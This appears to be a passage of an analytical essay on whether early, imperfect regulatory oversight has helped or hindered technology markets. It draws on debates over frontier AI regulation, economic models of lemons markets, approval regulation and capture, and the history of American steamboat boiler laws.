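# Whether early, imperfect regulatory oversight has historically supported or hindered technology markets

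## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Regulatory oversight is any arrangement by which a public body, or a private body answerable to one, checks what firms do and can act on what it finds. Most technologies that grew into large industries, from railways and electricity to aircraft and medicines, eventually came under some form of it. Economists and historians disagree about whether it brought customers and investors into those markets or reduced the number of firms and products in them. This disagreement now bears on the debate over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. People who want governments to oversee frontier AI often say that oversight helped earlier industries grow, even when it came late or worked badly. Their opponents point to industries that early or rigid rules held back.

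### Two readings of the same history

Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor who once worked at Facebook, argued in "The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence" that history shows economies grew to scale partly thanks to open, accountable and expert oversight, "even when implemented late or ineffectively at first". The essay appeared in The Information, a technology news site, on 25 April 2023, and Palihapitiya reposted it on 9 May on the research site of his firm, Social Capital.

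The rest of the essay answers five objections. Some people think it premature to regulate something that barely exists. Palihapitiya replies that AI improves by the day and its misuse is already easy to picture, so society may regret acting early less than acting late. Others fear that rules would close the open internet and weaken America against China. He answers that privacy laws already govern the internet, and that the United States can write the global standards or have others write them. For critics who say government has no record of regulating technology well, he cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans may buy, and asks how self-regulation worked out with tobacco. He grants that oversight bodies may create bureaucracy, but he wants the public to decide whether avoiding irreparable mistakes is worth a delay of months or even years.

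The fifth objection is that regulation kills innovation. He concedes that "there's no point in arguing otherwise", but argues that slower progress allows time to evaluate what is coming. He wants a new federal body to stress-test AI models and determine whether they are safe to use. He cites Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what users post, as an example of a framework too inflexible to fix.

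Palihapitiya appeals to history in his essay but includes little of it. The passage on the FDA concerns safety and competence. He names no industry that grew because of oversight, and he gives no sales figures.

Palihapitiya's emphasis has also shifted. In 2023 he was willing to consider a delay of years, but in August 2026 he warned that overly restrictive American rules would make foreign direct investment "go off of a cliff", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Palihapitiya described this as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic, in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reproduced. Neither remark retracts the essay, since a person can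 want a federal gatekeeper and still dislike a particular set of restrictions.

Other writers support the claim with more historical detail. The Nation's *Why Oversight Is Good for Business*, written a few years after the 2008 financial crisis, finds that in American finance, medicines and meat, distrust was followed by a law and then by long growth. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in the Brookings Institution's *History's message about regulating AI* that history supports oversight when it addresses a technology's effects, such as railway rates and worker safety, rather than the technology itself.

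The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution draws the opposite conclusion from the historical record in an essay for *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), a collection from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Sooran quotes the essay at length in *Cochrane's Law*. Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social consequences of a new technology, so a regulator who acts in advance is guessing. He says people dealt with the dangerous side effects of looms, cars and aircraft as they appeared, and that "there has always been time to learn". He asks whether a safety regulator looking at aeroplanes in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. He argues that delay also does harm, citing the Chinese emperors who ended ocean voyages in the 1430s, Europe's near-ban on genetically modified food, and nuclear power. He also raises the problem of regulatory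 capture, in which regulation is used to serve the firms it covers, for instance by keeping out rivals.

In the conclusion of his essay, which Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints, Cochrane still relies on competition, the rule of law, and institutions that "detect and remedy problems as they occur". In a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, he repeated his advice to wait and see, and asked anyone proposing a rule to first document a market failure and then show that the rule would fix it.

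Sooran condenses this into a law: do not regulate a new technology until there is enough experience to understand its full impact. Taken literally, that would rule out regulation for ever, since Cochrane observes that scholars still cannot agree whether the industrial revolution helped or hurt democracy. Cochrane's own wording is milder, allowing rules once "a concrete understanding of the problems has emerged", a standard a government could meet. He and Palihapitiya then disagree mostly about whether the mistakes made in the meantime can be undone. "Always time to learn" is a safe generalisation only about technologies whose accidents left people able to learn from them.

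### Four claims in one sentence

Palihapitiya's sentence runs together four claims that need different evidence:

- Oversight enlarged the market.
- It did so although it came late.
- It did so although it worked badly at first.
- It did so because it was transparent, accountable and expert.

If oversight did not enlarge the market, there is nothing for the other three to explain. Testing whether it did requires a counterfactual estimate of what would have happened to the same market without that oversight.

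If oversight that arrived decades late still helped an industry, a government has less to lose by waiting, and Cochrane could cite the same cases to support delay. An advocate of acting now therefore has to show that late oversight did worse than earlier oversight would have done.

"Badly at first" implies that someone later corrected the oversight, so the evidence has to include the corrections and what prompted them, as well as the rules that nobody corrected. The bad outcome here is lock-in, in which an early rule persists after the technology or the evidence has changed. The type of flaw also matters. A rule that requires the wrong thing and is enforced can do considerable harm, while one with too few inspectors or trivial fines may do little before it is amended.

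Some people defend imperfect rules for reasons unrelated to growth. An opinion piece quoted in Slashdot's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2023) told regulators not to fear "imperfect rules that slow a young industry", because much of the AI industry wanted someone to slow it down. This may be a good reason to accept a smaller or slower market, but it doesn't support the claim that oversight makes markets bigger.

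The claim about transparency, accountability and expertise is the hardest to test. Testing it requires comparing regulators that differ in those qualities but oversee much the same product. Without that comparison, the reasoning easily becomes circular, because people can call successful agencies expert and accountable afterwards and dismiss the failures as the wrong kind of oversight.

### Early, late, and by whose clock

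In this debate, "early" can mean before serious harm has occurred or before anyone understands the technology. Microsoft's chief economist was using the first sense in May 2023 when he said, as The Information reported, that governments should wait until AI causes "real harm" before designing rules. Cochrane mostly uses the second. A law passed after hundreds of deaths, but before anyone has a sound account of what caused them, is late in the first sense and early in the second.

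*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can still change a young technology's course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become entrenched and hard to change. The paper also describes the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Robert Lindsay, a software founder, made the pacing problem his main point when he answered Palihapitiya in The Information two days after the original essay. He wrote that advances in AI come in days and weeks, while federal rules take years or decades.

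Whether aviation counts as a case of late oversight depends a good deal on when one dates the start of federal regulation. In 1926, twenty-three years after the first flight, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which provided for federal licensing of pilots and certification of aircraft. City Journal, arguing in 2026 for self-regulation of AI, instead counts fifty years from the Wright brothers to the Federal Aviation Administration.

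### Forms of oversight and measures of a market

Arguments about "regulation" also mix very different instruments. Disclosure rules require firms to publish or report information but not to ask permission. Under inspection, an official or accredited private examiner looks at the plant or product, usually with power to order repairs or stop its use. Approval regulation bars firms from selling or using a product until a regulator has judged test evidence and licensed it. Carpenter (2009), a political scientist at Harvard, treats the power to remove products quickly as nearly equivalent, and thinks that such a regime not only intervenes in an existing market but "also makes a market". Price regulation sets what firms may charge, and often which firms may operate.

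The overseer does not have to be a government department. Frazier and Walker (July 2026) discussed Google's proposal for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, an industry body working under a federal agency. It is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Apple's App Store, which Palihapitiya offers as a working example of a gatekeeper, differs because Apple reviews apps on its own behalf.

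Regulators need very different amounts of knowledge to use these instruments, and price regulation requires a great deal. When Alfred Kahn was dismantling American airline price controls in the 1970s, commercial aviation was about half a century old. Asked how the industry would evolve, he replied that if he knew the most efficient arrangement, he could simply order it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* uses his remark to explain why rigid rules go out of date. A disclosure rule requires far less foresight, so a case against early price controls or early design standards does not automatically count against early disclosure. A regulator who only required airlines to report crashes would be much less alarming than the one Cochrane imagines writing a complete rule book in 1910. Cochrane also cites airline deregulation as proof that regulation had stifled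 airlines, but his evidence concerns fares and routes, and Congress left the federal safety rules in place.

A market's health has several measures, and they can move in opposite directions. Sales show whether customers are buying, and the entry of new firms shows whether rivals can still get in. The cost of capital is the return investors demand before they lend to a firm or buy its shares, so a lower one means they see less risk. New products are the usual proxy for innovation. Safety covers harm to buyers and to third parties. Because third parties neither buy nor sell the product, its price does not reflect the harm to them.

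An approval rule might cut the number of new products by a third and still raise total sales, if customers are more willing to buy the products that remain. Palihapitiya's essay is consistent only if success is measured by total sales, because he concedes that innovation slows but says the market grows anyway. Cochrane, who cares most about new products and new firms, could call the same industry a failure. A rule that prevents harm to third parties may shrink a market and still be well worth having, but it would not be an example of oversight helping the market grow.

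### Why growth after a law proves little

The Nation tells its readers that they need no "higher math" to see that regulation has been good for American business. A little arithmetic does help. Imagine an industry with sales of $100 million that grows 20% a year. After five years it sells $249 million, and the government passes a safety law. Growth continues at 20%, and five years later sales stand at $619 million. A supporter of the law can truthfully report that sales more than doubled once it passed, and that the industry added $370 million in the five years after it against $149 million in the five years before. Yet the growth rate never moved. What the law did depends entirely on what growth would have been without it:

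| Annual growth without the law, years 5 to 10 | Sales in year 10 without the law | Effect of the law on sales in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the market was about to mature) | $401 million | +$218 million |
| 20% (nothing was about to change) | $619 million | none |
| 30% (the market was about to take off) | $924 million | −$305 million |

The recorded sales are identical in all three rows. No amount of staring at them will show which row is the true one.

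Several features of the historical record tend to make early regulation look more helpful than it was. People remember the industries that survived, so a regulated survivor looks like a success for regulation, while a product that rules eliminated early has no later sales to measure. The record also omits some products that failed because nobody trusted them and no regulator existed. Governments often introduce rules together with other support, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Nation credits the financial laws of the 1930s with half a century of stability, but the laws it lists include deposit insurance, a government guarantee, as well as disclosure rules and limits on borrowing. Its case for meat regulation links a 1906 law to a trade surplus a century later, but much else changed in American farming in between.

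Market growth may also lead to regulation. Mulligan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, start from the fixed cost of setting up and running a regulator. In simplified form, suppose that an agency costs *F* a year and brings a net benefit *b* to each of the *N* people affected. It is worth creating only if *bN* > *F*. If the agency costs $10 million and the benefit is $2 per person, the threshold is five million people. A product with two million users that gains 20% more each year passes that threshold in its sixth year, so the new agency starts work in a market that was already growing rapidly.

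The two economists found, as they expected, that more populous American states have more pages of law. Marginal Revolution's *Population predicts regulation* (2021) reports the same pattern in Australian states and Canadian provinces, though the reason for it is open to dispute. Bigger places may have more side effects worth regulating, or people harmed by a rule may find it harder to organise against it there. Under any of these explanations, size comes before the law, so a correlation between regulation and large markets does not by itself show which produced the other.

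### Comparisons that do better

A similar market without the law gives a better estimate of the counterfactual. Suppose a neighbouring state had no safety law, and growth there fell from 18% a year to 10% over the same period. The estimated effect of the law is the change in the state with it minus the change in the state without it: (20 − 20) − (10 − 18) = +8 percentage points a year. If the neighbour's growth had instead risen from 18% to 25%, the estimate would be −7. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that affected both states equally, such as a recession or a fall in the price of steel. The estimate is valid only if growth in both states would have changed by the same amount without the law.

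One such pair could mislead by chance. Staggered adoption, in which different places introduce a law at different dates, supplies many pairs, and the same coincidence is unlikely to recur at each of twenty dates. But adoption dates aren't random. Chicago Booth's *More People, More Problems*, summarizing Mulligan and Shleifer's work, notes that more populous states adopt particular laws earlier. A careless study may therefore end up comparing New York with Wyoming. Careful researchers check that early and late adopters were on similar paths before any law passed. They also avoid using a state that adopted long ago as the comparison for one adopting now, because the old law's effects may still be building up.

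When a whole country adopts a law on one day, researchers can sometimes compare covered firms with exempt ones, such as firms just above and just below a size limit. This comparison can mislead because the two groups sell to the same customers. If customers switch from exempt firms to covered ones, so that covered firms' sales rise from 100 to 110 and exempt firms' sales fall from 100 to 90, the comparison shows a gap of 20 in favour of oversight even though the market as a whole has not grown. The comparison can also hide a real gain if public confidence in the covered firms extends to the exempt ones.

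For many of the famous cases no such comparison exists, so the evidence has to come from the timing of events and what firms did. Companies' requests to be regulated are often cited as evidence, but they need careful interpretation. The Nation points out that Oscar Mayer and other reputable meatpackers pressed for the inspection law of 1906. They presumably expected to gain from it, either because inspection would bring back wary customers or because it would burden smaller competitors, as the economist George Stigler's theory of capture would predict. Rising sales with new firms still entering the market would suggest the first explanation, while rising prices with fewer new firms entering would suggest the second.

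## How oversight can enlarge or shrink a market

The meatpackers who asked for federal inspection in 1906 may have wanted to win back wary customers or to burden smaller rivals. Economists have a theory for each motive, and the one about wary customers starts with the example of used cars.

### The lemons problem

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why a car loses so much of its value as soon as it leaves the showroom. He answered that the owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon" (a bad car), but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell. Economists call this the lemons problem.

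In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could leave both sides better off. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which buyers value at 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*. That is less than the price, so no cars sell at any price. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

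### What an imperfect inspection can do

In a simpler hypothetical market, half the sellers offer a product worth 100 to buyers, and half offer one worth nothing. A good product costs 60 to supply and a bad one costs nothing. Buyers who cannot tell the two products apart will pay at most 50, so the good sellers leave.

Suppose an inspector passes every good product and half the bad ones. Out of 100 products, 50 good and 25 bad get through, and a passed product is worth 5,000/75 = 66.7 on average. That covers the seller's cost of 60, so trade resumes. If the inspection adds a fee of 10 to each good product, sellers need 70 and trade stops again. It also stops if the inspection is free but passes 80% of the bad products, because a passed product is then worth only 5,000/90 = 55.6 on average.

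In general, good sellers stay in the market if

*qV* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*) ≥ *c* + fee

Here *q* is the share of good products among those submitted, *V* is what a good product is worth to a buyer, *f* is the share of bad products that pass, and *c* is the cost of supplying a good product. The fee is what inspection adds to that cost. The left side is the most a well-informed buyer will pay for a passed product. The formula assumes that every good product passes, that bad ones are worthless and that buyers care only about average value.

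With the numbers above, the inspector can be remarkably lax, provided that inspection is cheap:

| Fee per good product | Largest share of bad products the inspector can pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 0% |

So imperfect oversight can be enough, as it must be for Palihapitiya's sentence to hold, but only if it catches enough bad products. Improving a free inspector from missing 90% of bad products to missing 70% doesn't increase sales, but a further improvement to 65% opens the market. Early oversight could therefore look useless for years and then succeed after a modest improvement.

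Oversight can also close a market that was working. Inspection brings good sellers back only where distrust was keeping them out. If 70% of products are good, buyers will pay 70 without inspection, which already covers good sellers' costs of 60. A compulsory inspection that costs 20 and passes 80% of the bad products raises the value of a passed product to 74.5, but it raises good sellers' costs to 80, so they leave.

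Mason and Sterbenz (1994), in *Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size*, found that an imperfect test can either ease or worsen the lemons problem, and that a small increase in the test's cost can expand the market. The higher cost might do this by deterring bad sellers. Suppose an inspector passes 30% of bad products and charges every applicant, pass or fail. At a charge of 20, bad sellers find it worth applying, so a passed product is worth 76.9 to buyers. Good sellers need 80, so they leave. At a charge of 35, a 30% chance of receiving at most 100 is too little for bad sellers to apply, so only good products are submitted. Buyers will then pay up to 100, which is enough for good sellers, who now need 95.

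All of this depends on buyers knowing how accurate the check is. Suppose the inspector passes 80% of bad products but buyers believe the figure is 50%. They will pay up to 66.7, so good sellers return and sales rise. Yet a passed product is worth 55.6 on average and sells for at least 60, so buyers lose money on average. This is false assurance, or more trust in a check than its accuracy warrants. Until buyers find out, no one can tell it from useful inspection by looking at sales figures. Undeserved distrust also does damage. If the inspector passes only 50% of bad products but buyers believe the figure is 80%, they will pay no more than 55.6, which is too little for good sellers, and the market stays shut.

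The condition leaves out harm to third parties, because *V* counts only what the product is worth to its buyer. If buyer and seller together gain 40 from each sale of a good product, and each sale does 50 of damage to a bystander, trade goes ahead even though society loses 10 per sale. Much of the harm people fear from frontier AI would fall on third parties in this way.

### Compulsory tests and confidence

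In the example, an inspector helps by removing bad products. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff argue in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009) that approval regulation can raise sales even if it removes hardly any bad products. In their model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows how good a new product is, though the firm has the better guess. The firm can run up to two experiments, whose results are public, and then submit the product or drop it. The regulator applies a stricter standard than the firm would and can refuse approval.

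Suppose the existing evidence for a stronger product amounts to 2 successes in 6 trials, and for a weaker one to 1 in 6. The regulator requires an expected success rate of at least 35%, so neither product qualifies yet. One more success would raise the stronger product to 3/7, or 43%, and qualify it. The weaker one would reach only 2/7, or 29%, and would need a second success to qualify at 3/8, or 37.5%. Without the regulator, the firm would have sold either product immediately and saved the cost of testing.

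Consumers in the model use one product at a time, learn from experience and lose something when they give a product up. Because the tests have reduced uncertainty about the alternatives, consumers switch sooner to better or cheaper products. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people may use more of a regulated product even if regulation does little to improve its average safety. A cost-benefit study that counts only the accidents avoided would miss this gain.

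The model assumes that consumers see the test results, but the paper acknowledges that they often do not. The paper adds that the gain in confidence disappears if people think the firm is deceiving the regulator or colluding with it. The model also leaves out sudden disasters and some of the costs of regulation. It therefore makes a confidence effect plausible, but only evidence from actual markets can show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

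### Common standards and secure investments

Oversight may increase trade even where nobody doubts a product's quality. If 1,000 buyers would each spend $20 checking the same product, one published test costing $5,000 saves them $15,000. A common technical standard lets a parts maker sell to users of every brand of machine, and it spares buyers the risk of choosing a system that suppliers later abandon. Carvão and colleagues list standard-setting as one way rules can expand markets. However, industry bodies write many standards without government help, so only the cases where firms failed to agree favour a public regulator.

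Predictable rules can bring investment forward. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and has no resale value. Next year the government will announce, with equal probability, either lenient rules that would make the plant worth 180 or strict ones that would make it worth 40. The plant is worth 110 on average, so building today brings an expected gain of 10. If the firm waits, it will build only if the rules are lenient. Its expected gain is then half of 80, or 40, which is worth about 36 today at a discount rate of 10%. The firm will therefore wait, and half the time it will never build. If the government instead announced a moderate rule today that made the plant worth 110, the firm would have no reason to delay.

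McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that under reasonable assumptions a firm should hold off until a project's benefits reach twice its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives or lower interest rates. Starting with a flawed rule and fixing it later can therefore discourage investment, because each expected correction gives firms another reason to wait. Governments could reduce this problem, though not remove it, by announcing in advance when they will review a rule and what evidence will count.

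Owners of long-lived plants also risk government price cuts after they build. If a plant cost 100 to build and costs only 5 a year to run, its owner will keep it running for any annual revenue above 5, so the government can force prices down without losing the service. Investors who foresee this will stay away or demand a higher return. A law that entitles owners to a fair return, and lets a court enforce it, restrains the government as well as the firm, so it could lower the firm's cost of capital even while limiting its profits.

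### Compliance costs, delay and capture

Many compliance costs are the same for large and small firms. An approval that costs $1 million adds $1 to the price of each unit if the firm sells a million, and $100 if it sells ten thousand. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that big drug companies bear the cost of FDA approval far more easily than small innovators. Peltzman also holds that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking law after the 2008 crisis, led many smaller banks to exit. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, though, so the law can explain only part of the decline.

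Regulatory delay takes the largest share of sales from products that become obsolete quickly. A two-year review eliminates a fifth of the sales of a product that will be obsolete in ten years, but two thirds of the sales of one that will be obsolete in three. Even routine review can raise prices. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) cites a finding that natural gas cost 5 to 6% more when sold across state lines than within a state, because of the administrative costs and delays of federal review.

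Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, control over who may enter, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. He expected industries usually to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. The industry often wins because each firm has a lot at stake, while the cost is spread over millions of voters who have little reason to study the question. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former regulator of American air fares and routes, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

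Stigler's own statistical test concerned weight limits on lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted tight limits because lorries were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers wanted to use heavy lorries. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more lorries, the average railway journey was longer and roads were better. Texas and Louisiana showed the railways' influence clearly by halving the permitted load for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains.

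The evidence for Stigler's theory of regulatory capture is thinner than its fame suggests, so capture should be checked case by case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that sparsely populated states may have had both long railway journeys and good safety reasons to allow heavy lorries. They add that Congress deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of Stigler's paper, and that industries fought many of the period's environmental and consumer laws. A rule may also serve both an industry and the public, which Stigler hardly considered. His theory grew out of earlier work on electric utilities, in which he and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation lowered prices (ProMarket, 2022).

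### Early rules and late knowledge

Even a regulator that nobody has captured may act on bad information. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma; the other is that waiting makes a technology harder to control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes the British scholar David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, whole industries and cities depended on the car.

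Rules can become entrenched in the same way. Firms design factories to meet an early standard. Those that have paid to comply then have a reason to defend it against newcomers with a different design, so lock-in and regulatory capture reinforce each other.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some forecast of the mistakes. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, let alone the cost of the damage. This is a fair objection to unlimited spending on flexibility, but a review date or an expiry clause in a law costs little.

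The severity of the dilemma also varies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the conflict between knowledge and control is real but rarely crippling. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before their emissions were controlled, but the chemistry of exhaust was understood, and regulation caught up. The article finds control hardest where the cause of harm is itself new, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. It also warns that catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

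Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a regulator who does not know what developers are learning about a technology's dangers. In their model, developers gain more than society does from continuing, or bear less of the harm, and no one can undo research. A steady tax on research works badly because each year without a disaster makes developers a little more optimistic, so they continue past the point at which the regulator, with the same information, would stop. The policy with the best guaranteed result charges nothing extra for research up to a hard limit and then stops it. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets selected firms try a product on real customers under supervision and within limits.

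If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the limit as it does. This addresses lock-in, but it requires a regulator expert enough to know when to adjust. Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge each policy by its worst case, and a government that cared more about average results might well choose a looser policy.

### Whether buyers need a public regulator

The lemons problem shows that buyers need information, but a government is only one source of it. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and chains as remedies. In the example above, a good seller could promise a refund to anyone whose product turned out to be worthless. The promise would cost an honest seller nothing but ruin a dishonest one, so the market would open without an inspector. A brand works more slowly, because customers punish a bad product by not coming back. Akerlof thought this explained why American chain restaurants clustered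 along highways, where travellers know nothing about the local cooks.

Voluntary testing strengthens the objection. If a test is cheap and credible, the sellers of the best products will take it and publish their results. Buyers will then think less of sellers who publish nothing, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to take the test too. The International Center for Law & Economics asks whether consumer-protection laws are still needed now that people have online ratings and other new ways to share information.

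These remedies have weaknesses. A refund helps only if the buyer can recognise the defect while the seller is still in business, which is doubtful for a medicine that causes cancer after twenty years. A certifier paid by sellers has a reason to pass bad products, raising *f* without telling anyone. Reputation can concentrate power. Akerlof observed that investors in India relied on a few trusted managing agencies, which controlled about two thirds of the net worth of the country's public companies.

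Insurers look more promising, because they lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. But insurance has its own lemons problem, since the people most eager to buy it tend to be the worst risks. In a 1956 American survey that Akerlof cites, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 and only 31% of those over 65. Liability insurers also pay only for harm their customers are legally liable for, up to the policy limit. Private checks therefore protect bystanders mainly where courts can hold someone liable.

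A public regulator can require a test that the firm would rather not run, and can stop the sale if the result is bad. In the model of Carpenter and his colleagues, the gain in confidence depends on this power. Private and public checks can also work side by side. Carpenter notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that approval rules already coexist with liability and other forms of governance in many fields.

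Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, proposes that the government decide how much risk is acceptable and license private companies to check that AI firms stay within that limit. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a July 2025 article in The Hill Times, a Canadian political newspaper, she argued that competition among the licensed companies would hold down costs and that insurance would encourage businesses to adopt AI. The licensed companies might also compete by being lenient, so the government would still have to measure how many bad products each one approved.

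## Whether weak oversight gets repaired in steamboats, railways and aviation

Whether anyone tightens lax inspections depends on politics, money and how quickly failures come to light. Public oversight of American steamboats, British railways and American airlines was weak or badly designed at first, but it improved in all three industries. The main reforms took between eight years and half a century, and their effects are much easier to find in accident figures than in ticket sales.

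### The steamboat law of 1838

Steamboats on American rivers ran on high-pressure boilers, which sometimes burst. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen and showed that a boiler could fail without a sudden jump in pressure.

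Congress had a workable remedy available before the research was finished. Mashaw (2008), a legal scholar writing in the Yale Law Journal, describes a bill that a House committee drafted in 1832 to require a hydrostatic test of every boiler at least once every three months. In this test, an inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure well above the working level, so that a weak boiler leaks instead of exploding. The committee doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate steamboats and did not push for its own bill, which did not pass.

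On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded, and about 150 people died or went missing. That July, Congress passed the first Steamboat Act, which required federal district judges to appoint inspectors to make sure that hulls were sound and boilers safe. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law-review Note that compares early safety laws with a vetoed California AI bill, Lindsey (2026) blames the Act's vagueness. The Act never defined "safe", and nobody supervised the inspectors nationally, so standards varied from port to port. Judges knew little about boilers, and most people who did had a financial stake in the business.

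The way inspectors were paid weakened oversight further. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) points out that an inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, so inspectors depended entirely on the sellers they certified. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little by looking at a boiler, and the Act did not require the hydrostatic test that the 1832 bill had proposed. The Act also treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because most owners had too little money to pay.

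### The repair of 1852

Congress replaced this system on 30 August 1852, thirty-three days after the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson River while racing another boat. At least 70 people died, and the boat had carried two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Lindsey calls the disaster an explosion, but it was a fire, so boiler tests would not have prevented it. The new law also required inspectors to check each boat's precautions against fire. The law also responded to older complaints. According to Langlois and colleagues, people began complaining about the 1838 Act almost as soon as it passed, and western boat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections.

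The new Act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required a yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times working pressure. Every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not hold it shut to gain speed. Pilots and engineers needed licences. Congress also made a concession to owners by dropping the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Stigler's theory would predict such a concession, but the industry's influence did not make the law useless.

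Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the President, oversaw the local inspectors, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. Mashaw describes them as a board with power to write rules, grant licences and decide cases, using the best scientific understanding of the day. The board required an automatic "safety guard" on boilers, which officials wanted as insurance against careless engineers, but the engineers rebelled and the device was gone by the early 1860s.

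### Fewer explosions, but no visible rush of passengers

Langlois and his co-authors assembled yearly figures for boiler explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers, meaning the Mississippi and its tributaries. Adding up those figures for the years before and after each Act gives these totals, where person-miles include both passengers and crew:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
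|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | 90 | 940 | 3.5 | 25 | 265 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 16.9 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate in the table fell by almost two thirds after the 1838 Act, but travel was already getting safer before then. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, the age of the fleet and the crowding of the boats, they found no effect from the 1838 Act. For the 1852 Act, their estimate implies about 65% fewer explosions than the trend would have produced. As a check, they also tested false dates for the 1852 Act, and found no effect for 1848 or 1850 and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856.

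They also projected explosion rates for 1853 to 1860 as if nothing had changed in 1852. At actual traffic levels, the projected rates imply about 130 explosions, compared with the 47 that happened. At ten to twelve deaths per explosion, the difference is roughly 900 to 1,000 lives. But the projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 and less than twice the actual rate in 1860, so part of the law's effect was to bring forward improvements that boatbuilders were going to make anyway.

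The main rival explanation is better equipment. Pumps that kept feeding water to the boiler while a boat was stopped, glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends all came into wide use just before 1852. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings, which few people on the rivers had read. Langlois and his co-authors suspect that this federally funded research saved more lives than the rules did. Still, explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, the first year of the new inspections, while traffic rose 13%. Equipment that spread over several years does not easily explain such a sudden drop. The study is a first draft and contains slips (the inputs printed for one test give 3.9 rather than the reported 5.3, though both pass), but no other source comes as close to showing what would have happened without the rules.

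Other figures overstate the law's effect. A supporter's letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reported in 1853 that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the seven months since the Act took effect, compared with more than 500 deaths in the same months of 1852. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) credits the Act with a fall in steamboat deaths from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million thirty years later. The letter covers only the law's best year, and the thirty-year comparison credits the Act with the effects of later laws and of improvements to boats and rivers.

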